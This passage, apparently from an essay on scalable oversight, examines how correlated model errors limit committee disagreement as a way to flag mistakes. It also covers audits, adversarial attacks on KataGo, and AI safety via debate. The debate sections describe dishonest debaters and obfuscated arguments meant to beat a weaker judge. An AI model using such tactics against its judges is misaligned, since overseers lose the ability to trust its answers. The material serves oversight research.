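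The correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The study calls GPT-4.1 a frontier model, but the version used in a later re-run dates from April 2025 and, unlike newer models, does not reason at length before answering. A smaller check of newer Anthropic models on 48 questions found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. It was also slightly less accurate overall than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6.

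Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to find out why samples agree on wrong answers. They treated each sample as an independent draw from fixed probabilities for that question, such as 70% for option B and 20% for option C. This calculation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five newer open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of the agreement. Extra samples from one model therefore mostly give a more precise estimate of its answer probabilities, and its most probable answer may be wrong.

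The correlation between two models' errors shows what this costs in disputes. If two models each err at rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both are wrong on

b = e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

of the questions. When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so

flagged share = (1 − e)(1 − ρ)

The flagged share can never exceed 1 − ρ on such questions, however accurate the models are.

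*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates this correlation for juries of language models that vote on which of two replies is better. When every vote came from the same Qwen3 model, the errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Disagreement between two such votes would flag at most 6% of errors. For MiniMax's models the correlation was about 0.7, so disagreement would flag at most about a third. Increasing the jury from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

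Juries drawn from different model families also did worse than independent errors would predict. This matters less for disagreement routing, because a jury of three returns the wrong verdict when two members are mistaken, while the same three models used as a committee would disagree and send the question to the expert.

### Flawed keys and narrow choices

All these figures depend on the answer key being correct. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that both find the true answer are counted as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with better models.

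Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions, and two models make independent mistakes that fall evenly across the wrong options. If each model truly errs on 20% of questions, the two give the same answer on 46% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each truly errs on 2%, that figure rises to 96%. With a correct key, it would be 33% in both cases. A few errors in the key can therefore produce the pattern that Kim and Goel report, in which better models seem to make more similar mistakes.

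Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of what those two teams found, because their models failed too many questions for a few wrong keys to matter much. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, two models that Goel and colleagues single out, scored only 41% and 51% on MMLU-Pro. The objection is much stronger for 2026 models that miss only a few per cent of a benchmark, because wrong keys could make up a large part of their apparent errors. It also applies to human ratings. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from the human rating correlated at roughly 0.65, but any quirk in the human rating would show up in every model's departure.

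The chance levels of 33% and 13% for multiple-choice questions are correct only if all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make some of them very tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore sets the chance level separately for each question, according to how often other models' wrong answers coincide. This is a fair way to test whether two particular models are unusually alike, but it is the wrong correction for counting shared errors. When every model chooses the same wrong option, the chance level for that question rises, and the shared error is treated as chance agreement.

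Models may also give the same answer because they favour the same position in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that shuffling the options cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, although the test had only 48 questions, so these figures are imprecise. The model chose the last option about 16% of the time, regardless of its content. Such habits probably explain only a little of the agreement between models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, but it came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

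Open questions should produce fewer matching errors, since there are many more ways to be wrong. The 80% flagged share on GSM8K supports this, and so do the AIME samples, whose wrong answers were often scattered. But open questions also remove lucky guesses. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a range of models the GPQA questions without the answer options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions. With four options, at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right one, which is enough to create a dispute. Chen counted only right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how many of those joint failures were shared errors and how many were disputes in which no model was right.

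Numerical forecasts are another test without answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, part of any forecast's error is luck. If three good forecasters each put an event at about 70% and it does not happen, all three are wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have foreseen, and only the rest reflects flaws the models share.

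### Measurements on 2026 models

The two large surveys cover models from early 2025 or before, and the experiments on disagreement mostly used models far smaller than current ones. Several 2026 studies have tested more recent models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models as judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies for which the better reply is known. Six frontier judges from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families were right about 90% of the time. Between frontier judges from different companies, the average correlation of errors was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Buying from several companies therefore brought almost no extra independence. In statistical terms, k judges whose errors have correlation ρ carry about as much information as

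k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Across all six judges the correlation averaged 0.44, so they were worth roughly 1.9.

Each comparison has only two possible answers, so the earlier formula applies. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.42, two frontier judges from different companies would flag about 52% of each other's errors.

The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of an open-weight judge was only 0.07. A weaker but different model might therefore expose more of a frontier model's mistakes than another frontier model would. But there would also be more disputes in which the weaker model is wrong, and the expert would have to deal with all of them. The pattern also depends on the task. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage, and the Gemini judges' errors were about as strongly correlated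 as those of the open-weight judges.

Chen estimates more directly what share of errors a large committee would flag. He tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the best model was wrong on 7.7%, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%. On the remaining 4.4%, at least one model answered correctly and so would have disputed the best model's answer. A committee of all 15 would therefore flag at least 57% of the best model's errors. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives at least 80%. Part of the flagged share comes from weak models guessing correctly. The expert would also have to review every question on which any of the 15 dissented.

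These results suggest that committees of current models flag roughly half to four-fifths of a strong model's errors on ordinary benchmark questions. That is useful, but far less than they would flag if the models' errors were independent. Combining models from different companies helps only slightly. In Chen's data, the average correlation on the mixed questions was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within a company and 0.38 between companies.

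Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole committee fails together. If three models each err on half of all questions, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three might fail together on none of the questions or on a quarter of them. Chen extended the pool to 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Adding more models to a committee may therefore remove fewer shared errors than pairwise tests would suggest.

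The 17 problems may be exceptionally hard, since 67 models of very different ability all missed them. But a wrong answer key, or a marking program that rejected correct answers, would produce the same result. An earlier version of Chen's marking program misread wordy answers. This shifted scores by five points on average, and by 26 for one model, so he had to mark everything again.

The most worrying 2026 result concerns confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts and write no text. Both kinds of model graded items such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria, and the researchers compared their grades with human ones. The researchers then took the 84 errors about which Jev, a commercial decision model, was most confident,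 and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had graded the same items.

The three models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 242 of 252 cases, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often the same models gave that grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong grade in 94.8% of cases. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Jev works quite differently from the language models, but they still usually made the same mistakes. A committee that paired Jev with one of the first three models would have raised a dispute on about 4% of Jev's errors.

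This is the opposite of what Hamidieh and colleagues found, and the tasks may explain why. Their method worked best on questions with one correct answer, whereas grading an essay involves judgement. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human grades on all seven sets of items graded on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, many of the 96% are different readings of the criteria, not mistakes about the essays. The committee would still not help an expert who wanted those conventions followed, because the models depart from them together.

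## Whether disagreement still flags errors past expert level

On benchmarks with answer keys, committees of current models are estimated to flag roughly half to four-fifths of a strong model's errors. Most questions past expert level have no answer key, so the share of errors flagged could change a lot without anyone noticing.

### Why shared errors might grow

Language models learn from much the same body of human writing, including its mistakes. A committee of models trained on medical texts from 1975 would probably have agreed that stress and stomach acid cause most ulcers. Most doctors of the time would have confirmed the answer, so a spot check would have found nothing wrong. Researchers didn't show that a bacterium causes most ulcers until the 1980s.

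As long as experts know more than the models, their labels remove many inherited mistakes. When the models repeat a popular wrong answer, the expert marks it wrong and training corrects it. But experts can't correct mistakes they believe themselves. As models improve, the mistakes that experts recognise disappear first, so a growing fraction of the remaining errors are ones the experts would also make. If those errors come from text that all the models were trained on, the committee members will tend to share them.

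Developers also train their models in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more on benchmarks. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey ways of training models with less human feedback. They warn that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as those signals depend less on independent evidence.

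### Why they might shrink

The same survey describes models that learn by running code, using tools and interacting with simulated environments, and some that generate their own practice tasks. Two models that practise on different tasks may have different gaps in their knowledge. Human misconceptions would also matter less, because a model can learn from a crash that its program is wrong, even if human experts would have made the same mistake.

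A model might escape a human assumption, as a recent claim in computer science suggests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on the speed of algorithms that researchers had long assumed to be true. If the disproof is correct, a committee that included the model behind it and a model that still followed the literature would have disagreed about the hypothesis, and the question would have reached an expert.

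Harder tasks also leave more room for wrong answers to differ. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, including 15% that both get wrong. If their wrong answers to those shared questions match 60% of the time, as on many multiple-choice tests, they give the same wrong answer on 9% of all questions, and disagreement flags 55% of each model's errors. If the answers are long and wrong ones match only 1% of the time, they give the same wrong answer on just 0.15% of questions, and disagreement flags over 99% of each model's errors.

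This advantage disappears if the committee only answers yes or no. Two models that wrongly accept a proof give the same answer even if each overlooked a different flaw. Comparing whole proofs doesn't solve the problem, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ in almost every line.

These two accounts make different predictions. If shared errors grow, disputes will become rare even on hard questions, and experts will find little wrong with the agreed answers, but later evidence will overturn many of those answers. If shared errors shrink, disputes will remain common on hard questions, and more of those disputes will be between two wrong answers. That would keep s low but make it harder to keep v low.

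### Go programs with a common blind spot

The board game Go allows a partial test, because machines play it far better than people and the final score shows who was right. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The strongest public program in 2022 was KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and more search steps, called visits, make the search more thorough.

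In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program started by playing randomly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the program was ahead on points. This attack worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule.

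Wang and colleagues then repeated the training, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72%. The attacker's training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It otherwise played badly and lost to human amateurs.

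For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. People had used the program since 2019 to play against and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies while playing a different opponent.

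People could carry out the attack more reliably. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer assistance. The same player won 14 of 15 games against someone else's version of KataGo, the top program on a public Go server, and also beat it after giving it nine free stones. Other people later used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

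In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions that contained such rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. The original attacker then lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 version at 32 visits. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to resist. The second was a Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, the kind of neural network that the vulnerable programs probably all used.

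| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
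| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The defences did help somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and the newly trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. All these results date from 2022 to 2024, so they do not show how vulnerable current programs are.

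Neither team ran the programs as a committee, so neither measured what share of ring positions disagreement would flag. But several programs from different developers lost to the same human strategy, which suggests that they would often have agreed that a doomed ring was safe. The automated attack's low transfer rates probably understate how often the programs share this error, because the attacker had to steer an unfamiliar opponent into the critical position before the opponent could misjudge it.

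Tseng and colleagues consider self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, a likely cause of the shared mistake. They base this on the vision transformer's loss of 2.5% of games at 512 visits to Wang and colleagues' original attacker, which had never trained against a program of that type. KataGo and the vision transformer learned from their own games, so they did not simply inherit the mistake from human players. This weakens the hope that training beyond human data will give each model its own errors. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack, so in this case an expert could have corrected the committee if disagreement had flagged the position.

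Disagreement between versions of KataGo, or between shorter and longer searches, could still have flagged some errors. Attacks that worked on one version often worked less well on another, so some weaknesses were specific to one version. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move at about 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits it preferred a winning move in eight of them, so comparing the two searches would have revealed a disagreement in those eight. But in five positions from games against a stronger version of the attacker, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

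The attacker would have been a valuable committee member alongside KataGo, because the two would have disagreed about who was winning in nearly every game. In 250 games using the early-pass attack, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The attacker estimated its own chance at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. However, an expert who trusted the stronger player would have sided with KataGo.

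Go is only one case, and the attackers chose the positions. But until someone measures what share of errors disagreement flags on the task at hand, the Go and benchmark results together make it safer to assume that shared errors grow.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, correctness can also be checked without relying on expert opinion. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and said their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a model-written Lean proof of each result.

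On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

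Formal proofs could show how often a committee agrees on a wrong answer to a question that experts cannot settle:

1. Each model answers whether a mathematical statement is true, and the overseer records the answers.
2. Other systems then look for a Lean proof of the statement or of its opposite.
3. Whenever they find one, the overseer checks whether it contradicts an answer on which the committee agreed.

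Accounts of the October release do not mention a test of this kind. Such a test would also cover only statements that someone manages to prove or disprove, because a failed search for a Lean proof leaves the question open. Those statements are probably easier than the rest. OpenAI's collection is even more selective, since it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish those too. The error rate among the published proofs therefore doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

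Someone must also check that the formal statement matches the original question. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times reports that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, but Hansen thinks it accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If one model writes both the formal statement and its proof, it could misread the question and still produce a proof that passes the computer's check.

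A dispute can be hard to interpret until a formal proof settles it. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. The model may have spotted a real error or been unable to follow the argument.

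Results in mathematics may also be too optimistic a guide to other fields. Developers can use automatic proof checking to train models not to make mistakes that would persist in medicine or policy advice, where no comparable check exists.

### Auditing agreed answers

In most fields, an overseer can still select agreed answers at random and have someone examine them much more carefully than usual. If a fraction r of the agreed answers are wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen answers contain no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit, with 95% confidence:

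r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 agreed answers finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Yi's check of 60 fields in the medical directories also found no errors, but with the smaller sample the upper bound is about 5%.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only a fraction c of them, the probability of a clean audit becomes (1 − c·r)ⁿ. The number of answers needed is then about

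n ≈ 3 / (c · r)

To put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, an auditor who catches half of all errors needs to check about 600 answers and find no errors, and one who catches a tenth needs to check about 3,000. An auditor who can't recognise any of the errors will learn nothing about the error rate from a sample of any size.

Past expert level, the catch rate is unknown. It is probably lowest for shared errors, because whatever misled every model may mislead the auditor too. In the earlier example, each of Committee C's models is wrong on 2% of questions, and about 1.6% of the committee's agreed answers are wrong. An audit of 300 agreed answers would find no errors less than 1% of the time if the auditor caught every error in the sample, 9% of the time if the auditor caught half of them, and 61% of the time if the auditor caught a tenth.

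An auditor who lacks the expertise to judge the answers will also reject some correct ones. If 1% of agreed answers are wrong, a sample of 300 contains about three errors. An auditor who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers would flag one or two real errors and about six correct answers. Someone would then have to work out which of the flagged answers are wrong. Help such as debate might raise the catch rate, but the overseer would have to measure that effect too.

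### Planted questions and later outcomes

An overseer can estimate the auditor's catch rate by including answers known to be wrong in the sample. If the auditor catches 50 out of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. A cautious overseer would assume 40%, and would then need about 750 answers in which the auditor finds no errors to conclude that the error rate is at most 1%.

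The overseer can also measure the committee's flagged share by planting questions whose answers are known but hard to find. It could multiply two large primes and ask the models for the factors, or use an unpublished theorem that has a Lean proof. The original versions of the withdrawn October manuscripts could test whether a committee detects a real mistake, until models train on reports of the error. All three sources are limited. Factoring may have little in common with the task that matters, and errors people have already found are probably easier to recognise than those they have missed.

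KataGo's history shows how planted questions can mislead. After training on hand-written ring positions, it resisted the original attack but still lost to new versions of it. Tseng and colleagues report that the differences between ring attacks look subtle to people and hardly change how hard the attacks are to defend against. An overseer who tested KataGo only on positions from the original attack could have concluded that the weakness was gone, so projects should keep their planted questions out of training and regularly write new ones.

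Some answers can be checked against later events, such as whether a forecast came true or a patient recovered. The overseer records the committee's answers in advance and later compares the error rates of agreed and disputed answers. This doesn't require anyone to know more than the models, but the results may arrive after the models have been replaced. The overseer also needs many similar cases, because luck affects individual outcomes. Questions that resolve quickly may be the ones models have practiced most, so the results may not carry over to advice whose effects take decades to appear.

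Random audits can also miss rare errors that someone could trigger deliberately. Ring positions seldom arise in ordinary games, so a random check of KataGo's moves would almost certainly have missed the problem, but an opponent who knew the attack could win most games. Finding such errors requires a deliberate search, and an overseer could train a model to look for questions that the committee agrees on but gets wrong. In Go, the final score showed when the search had succeeded, but on questions past expert level the overseer would need a formal proof, a planted answer or a later outcome.

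## How a weaker judge could settle a dispute between stronger models

When disagreement flags an error, someone still has to work out which answer is right. A judge who could neither find nor check the answer alone may still reach the right verdict if the whole dispute depends on a point small enough for the judge to check.

### Finding the step where two calculations part

Suppose two models calculate what a borrower owes after 1,024 days. Each day's balance is calculated from the previous day's using the contract's rules for interest, payments and late fees. The models report different final balances. The judge can work out the change for one day but doesn't have time to do so for all 1,024.

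Both models have kept a record of every daily balance, so the judge starts by comparing the two records for day 512. If the balances match, the records part later. If they differ, the records part on that day or earlier. Half of the days drop out either way, and the judge repeats the comparison in the middle of the half that remains. If the records first differ on day 649 and never match again, the search runs like this:

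| Comparison | Day | Balances | Days left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | differ | 641–672 |
| 6 | 656 | differ | 641–656 |
| 7 | 648 | match | 649–656 |
| 8 | 652 | differ | 649–652 |
| 9 | 650 | differ | 649–650 |
| 10 | 649 | differ | 649 |

The judge then calculates only the balance for day 649, starting from the day 648 balance that both models accept. If one record is correct throughout, this check shows which. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one comparison, so a million steps would take about 20 comparisons and a billion about 30.

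The search works only if the models record every step, along with everything the next step depends on, and cannot alter the records once the judge starts looking. They must also begin from the same balance and apply the same contract. Otherwise they may differ from the first day over something that checking the arithmetic cannot settle. The judge must also be able to carry out any single step correctly.

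### Arguments in ordinary language

Most disputes do not come with two matching records. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software, in which one model writes a large set of changes to a program and a second model reviews them:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
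2. The author traces the function on that input and defends the result.
3. The reviewer objects to a single step of the trace, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code).
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up which version the program uses, and does not need to understand the rest of the code. This works like the loan search, except that the debaters choose where to look.

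It is also less conclusive, because a wrong step in the loan record proves that the record is wrong, whereas a different version of the library might still behave as the author says. Marie Buhl, a co-author of the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate, describes the verdict on one small claim as a proxy for who would have won the whole debate. She expects judges to need less time to decide a single claim and to find it easier to get right. The quality of the proxy depends on how well the debaters choose the claim.

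*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the general procedure. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because only one model can win, each has an incentive to expose any weakness in the other's case.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every false statement that supports the lie, while the opponent needs to find only one that the judge can recognise as false. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues do not prove the claim, and it may hold for some subjects and judges but not for others. According to *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, finding a question and a dishonest strategy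 that reliably wins would count against it.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues have a mathematical result, but it concerns idealised debaters. To see the idea, suppose two models disagree about whether White can force a win from a given position in a board game. There may be far more possible continuations than a judge could examine. But if both models are perfect players, they can settle the question by playing the game out, with the model that answered "yes" taking White. The judge needs to know only the rules and who won.

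In complexity theory, a judge who can do only a moderate amount of work can settle the problems in the class NP by reading a single model's proof. In these problems, a "yes" answer has a proof short enough for the judge to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

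The theorem assumes perfect play. In the Go experiments, KataGo played losing moves in positions where a longer search found winning ones. A debater with that weakness would defend a true claim and lose. The theorem also assumes that both sides play to win. Members of an ordinary committee have only given different answers, and nothing ensures that they will look for the best objections to each other's answers.

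### Arguments too large to search

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an argument too large for anyone to search. Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two large primes. A standard test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors, but a dishonest model argues that N is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

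Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The test shows this, but the honest opponent cannot tell which one without factoring N. If it challenges a range at random, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose the point. Even if it picks the range with the false claim, the dishonest model can split that range into another 1,000 smaller ranges.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't rule against every argument that is too large to search, because a sound one would look the same. If N were prime, the opponent would also fail to find a false claim among the 1,000. In this example, the honest model could show the judge its own test, which is short enough to check by a step search. The problem is much worse when the honest side has good reasons to doubt a conclusion but no short proof that it is false.

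Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose naturally in the debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020. Similarly, Kovařík and Carey (2019) note in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that Go players sometimes deliberately complicate a game when they are losing.

One remedy is to require the side making an argument to write it out in full, in a form that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a form of debate with this requirement, in which the honest side can win with a limited amount of computing. In the software example, the models would have to write documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection to every piece of code. This gives up much of debate's appeal, because the models must explain everything, not only the part in dispute.

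### Making the prover find the flaw

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the short exchange and solve the problem by moving the burden of proof. One model, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator:

1. Alice divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
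4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that the human can judge directly.

Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, instead of Bob having to find the flaw in her argument. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the prime-number example, Bob can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates correctly imply that, on average, one of the 1,000 claims is false. To beat him, Alice must name a range for which 99.9% is clearly wrong. If she can't factor N either, she has no way to choose one.

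Bob could give the same estimates if N really were prime. Alice's argument would then be sound, but each estimate would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she would have almost no error to point out. The procedure therefore rejects some sound arguments along with the unsound ones. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

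The number of subclaims shows why this matters. If a conclusion needs all k subclaims to be true, and each has a probability of 1 − δ, then

P(all true) ≥ 1 − kδ

With δ at 0.1%, an argument with 20 subclaims is at least 98% likely to hold. With 1,000 subclaims, that lower bound falls to zero. An argument can also be stable because its evidence overlaps. If Alice supports her code with many tests, Bob may doubt each test and still have to accept that the code probably works.

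Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument whose subclaims it can solve. The prover needs only one such argument, so it doesn't matter if other arguments for the same claim are unstable. The researchers also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover. The main results cover yes-or-no questions where the correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that a limited checker could verify with the help of human judgement.

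The main theorem in an earlier version mistakenly defined stability by each subclaim's probability given the others. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's probability taken alone. The proof builds the estimator for one fixed prover by playing that prover repeatedly against itself. A project that replaces its prover would need a new estimator, and the theorem does not cover an ordinary committee member given Bob's role without such training.

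Rejecting sound arguments does little harm in training, where it only makes some correct answers unusable. It is riskier in disagreement routing, because a judge might take Alice's defeat as proof of Bob's answer when it shows only that Alice had no stable argument. For a yes-or-no dispute, it would be safer to let each model act as prover for its own answer. If both lose, the judge should leave the question open.

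### How much the judge has to read

Debate saves expert time only if the judge can ignore most of what the models write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this by debate query complexity, or DQC. This is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict every time, whatever the dishonest side writes. Their main theorem is

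PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

where f is a yes-or-no problem and n is the length of the question in bits. The "poly" means that the judge may also consult a moderately long set of notes, prepared in advance for all questions of that length. In words, if debate before a judge with limited time can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

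The proof uses a method called cross-examination. One debater writes out the entire calculation as simple logical operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The opponent gives the address of one operation that it says is wrong. The judge reads the address, then the operation's two inputs and its output, and checks that they fit. For a calculation with s operations,

DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3

A calculation of 1,024 operations therefore requires 13 bits, and one of a trillion operations requires 43.

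Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate over a million-bit question needs at least about 20 queries, the base-2 logarithm of a million, if the answer depends on every bit. They also say that about 20 is enough however complex the problem, which is a little too optimistic, because their theorem allows a multiple of 20 that depends on the problem. Even several times 20 is still very little to read.

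Most of those bits only specify where to look, which takes no expertise to follow. The expert makes one small judgement per dispute, and the time it takes hardly depends on how long the models spent reasoning. The expert's total workload would then depend mainly on the number of disputes. The hypothetical Committee B disputes 1,040 of 10,000 questions. If each check took five minutes, the expert could settle all the disputes in about 87 hours. If the expert had to spend a full day reviewing each pair of answers, the same disputes would take 1,040 working days.

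One model has to write out every operation, and the other has to find the wrong one, which is easy only for the unlimited debaters in the proof. The theorem also measures information in bits and does not account for the time needed to obtain it. Checking one logical operation takes seconds, but deciding whether a patient resembles the people in a clinical trial may take days and yields equally little information by the theorem's measure.

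Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models behave this way, and whether the result holds when the debaters cannot see how the judge works, as is the case with every human judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports one test on images, in which debate seemed to help mostly by preventing a model from exploiting the judge's quirks, rather than through the mechanism in the theory.

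### When the judge gets a small step wrong

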